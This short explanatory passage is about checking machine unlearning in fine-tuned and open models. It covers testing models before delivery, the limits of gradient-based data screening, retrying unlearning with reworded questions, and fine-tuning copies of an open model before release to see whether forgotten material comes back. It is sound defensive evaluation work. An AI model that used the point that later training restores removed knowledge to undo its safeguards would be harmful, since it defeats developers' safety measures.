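A company that fine-tunes models for its customers can test each model before handing it over. It can also screen the training data with gradient-based scores, but these failed on one of the two models in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiment, so they can't replace testing the trained model. If a model fails the test, the company can return to the previous version, or it can repeat the unlearning, this time with reworded questions as Yoon and colleagues suggest, and test again.

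The developer of an open model has to imitate later training before releasing the model. This means fine-tuning copies of it on general instructions, on the retain set, and on harmless text in the same format as the forgotten material, using several learning rates and seeds. The worst result among the copies that still work well is a better guide to what users will have than the released model's score.
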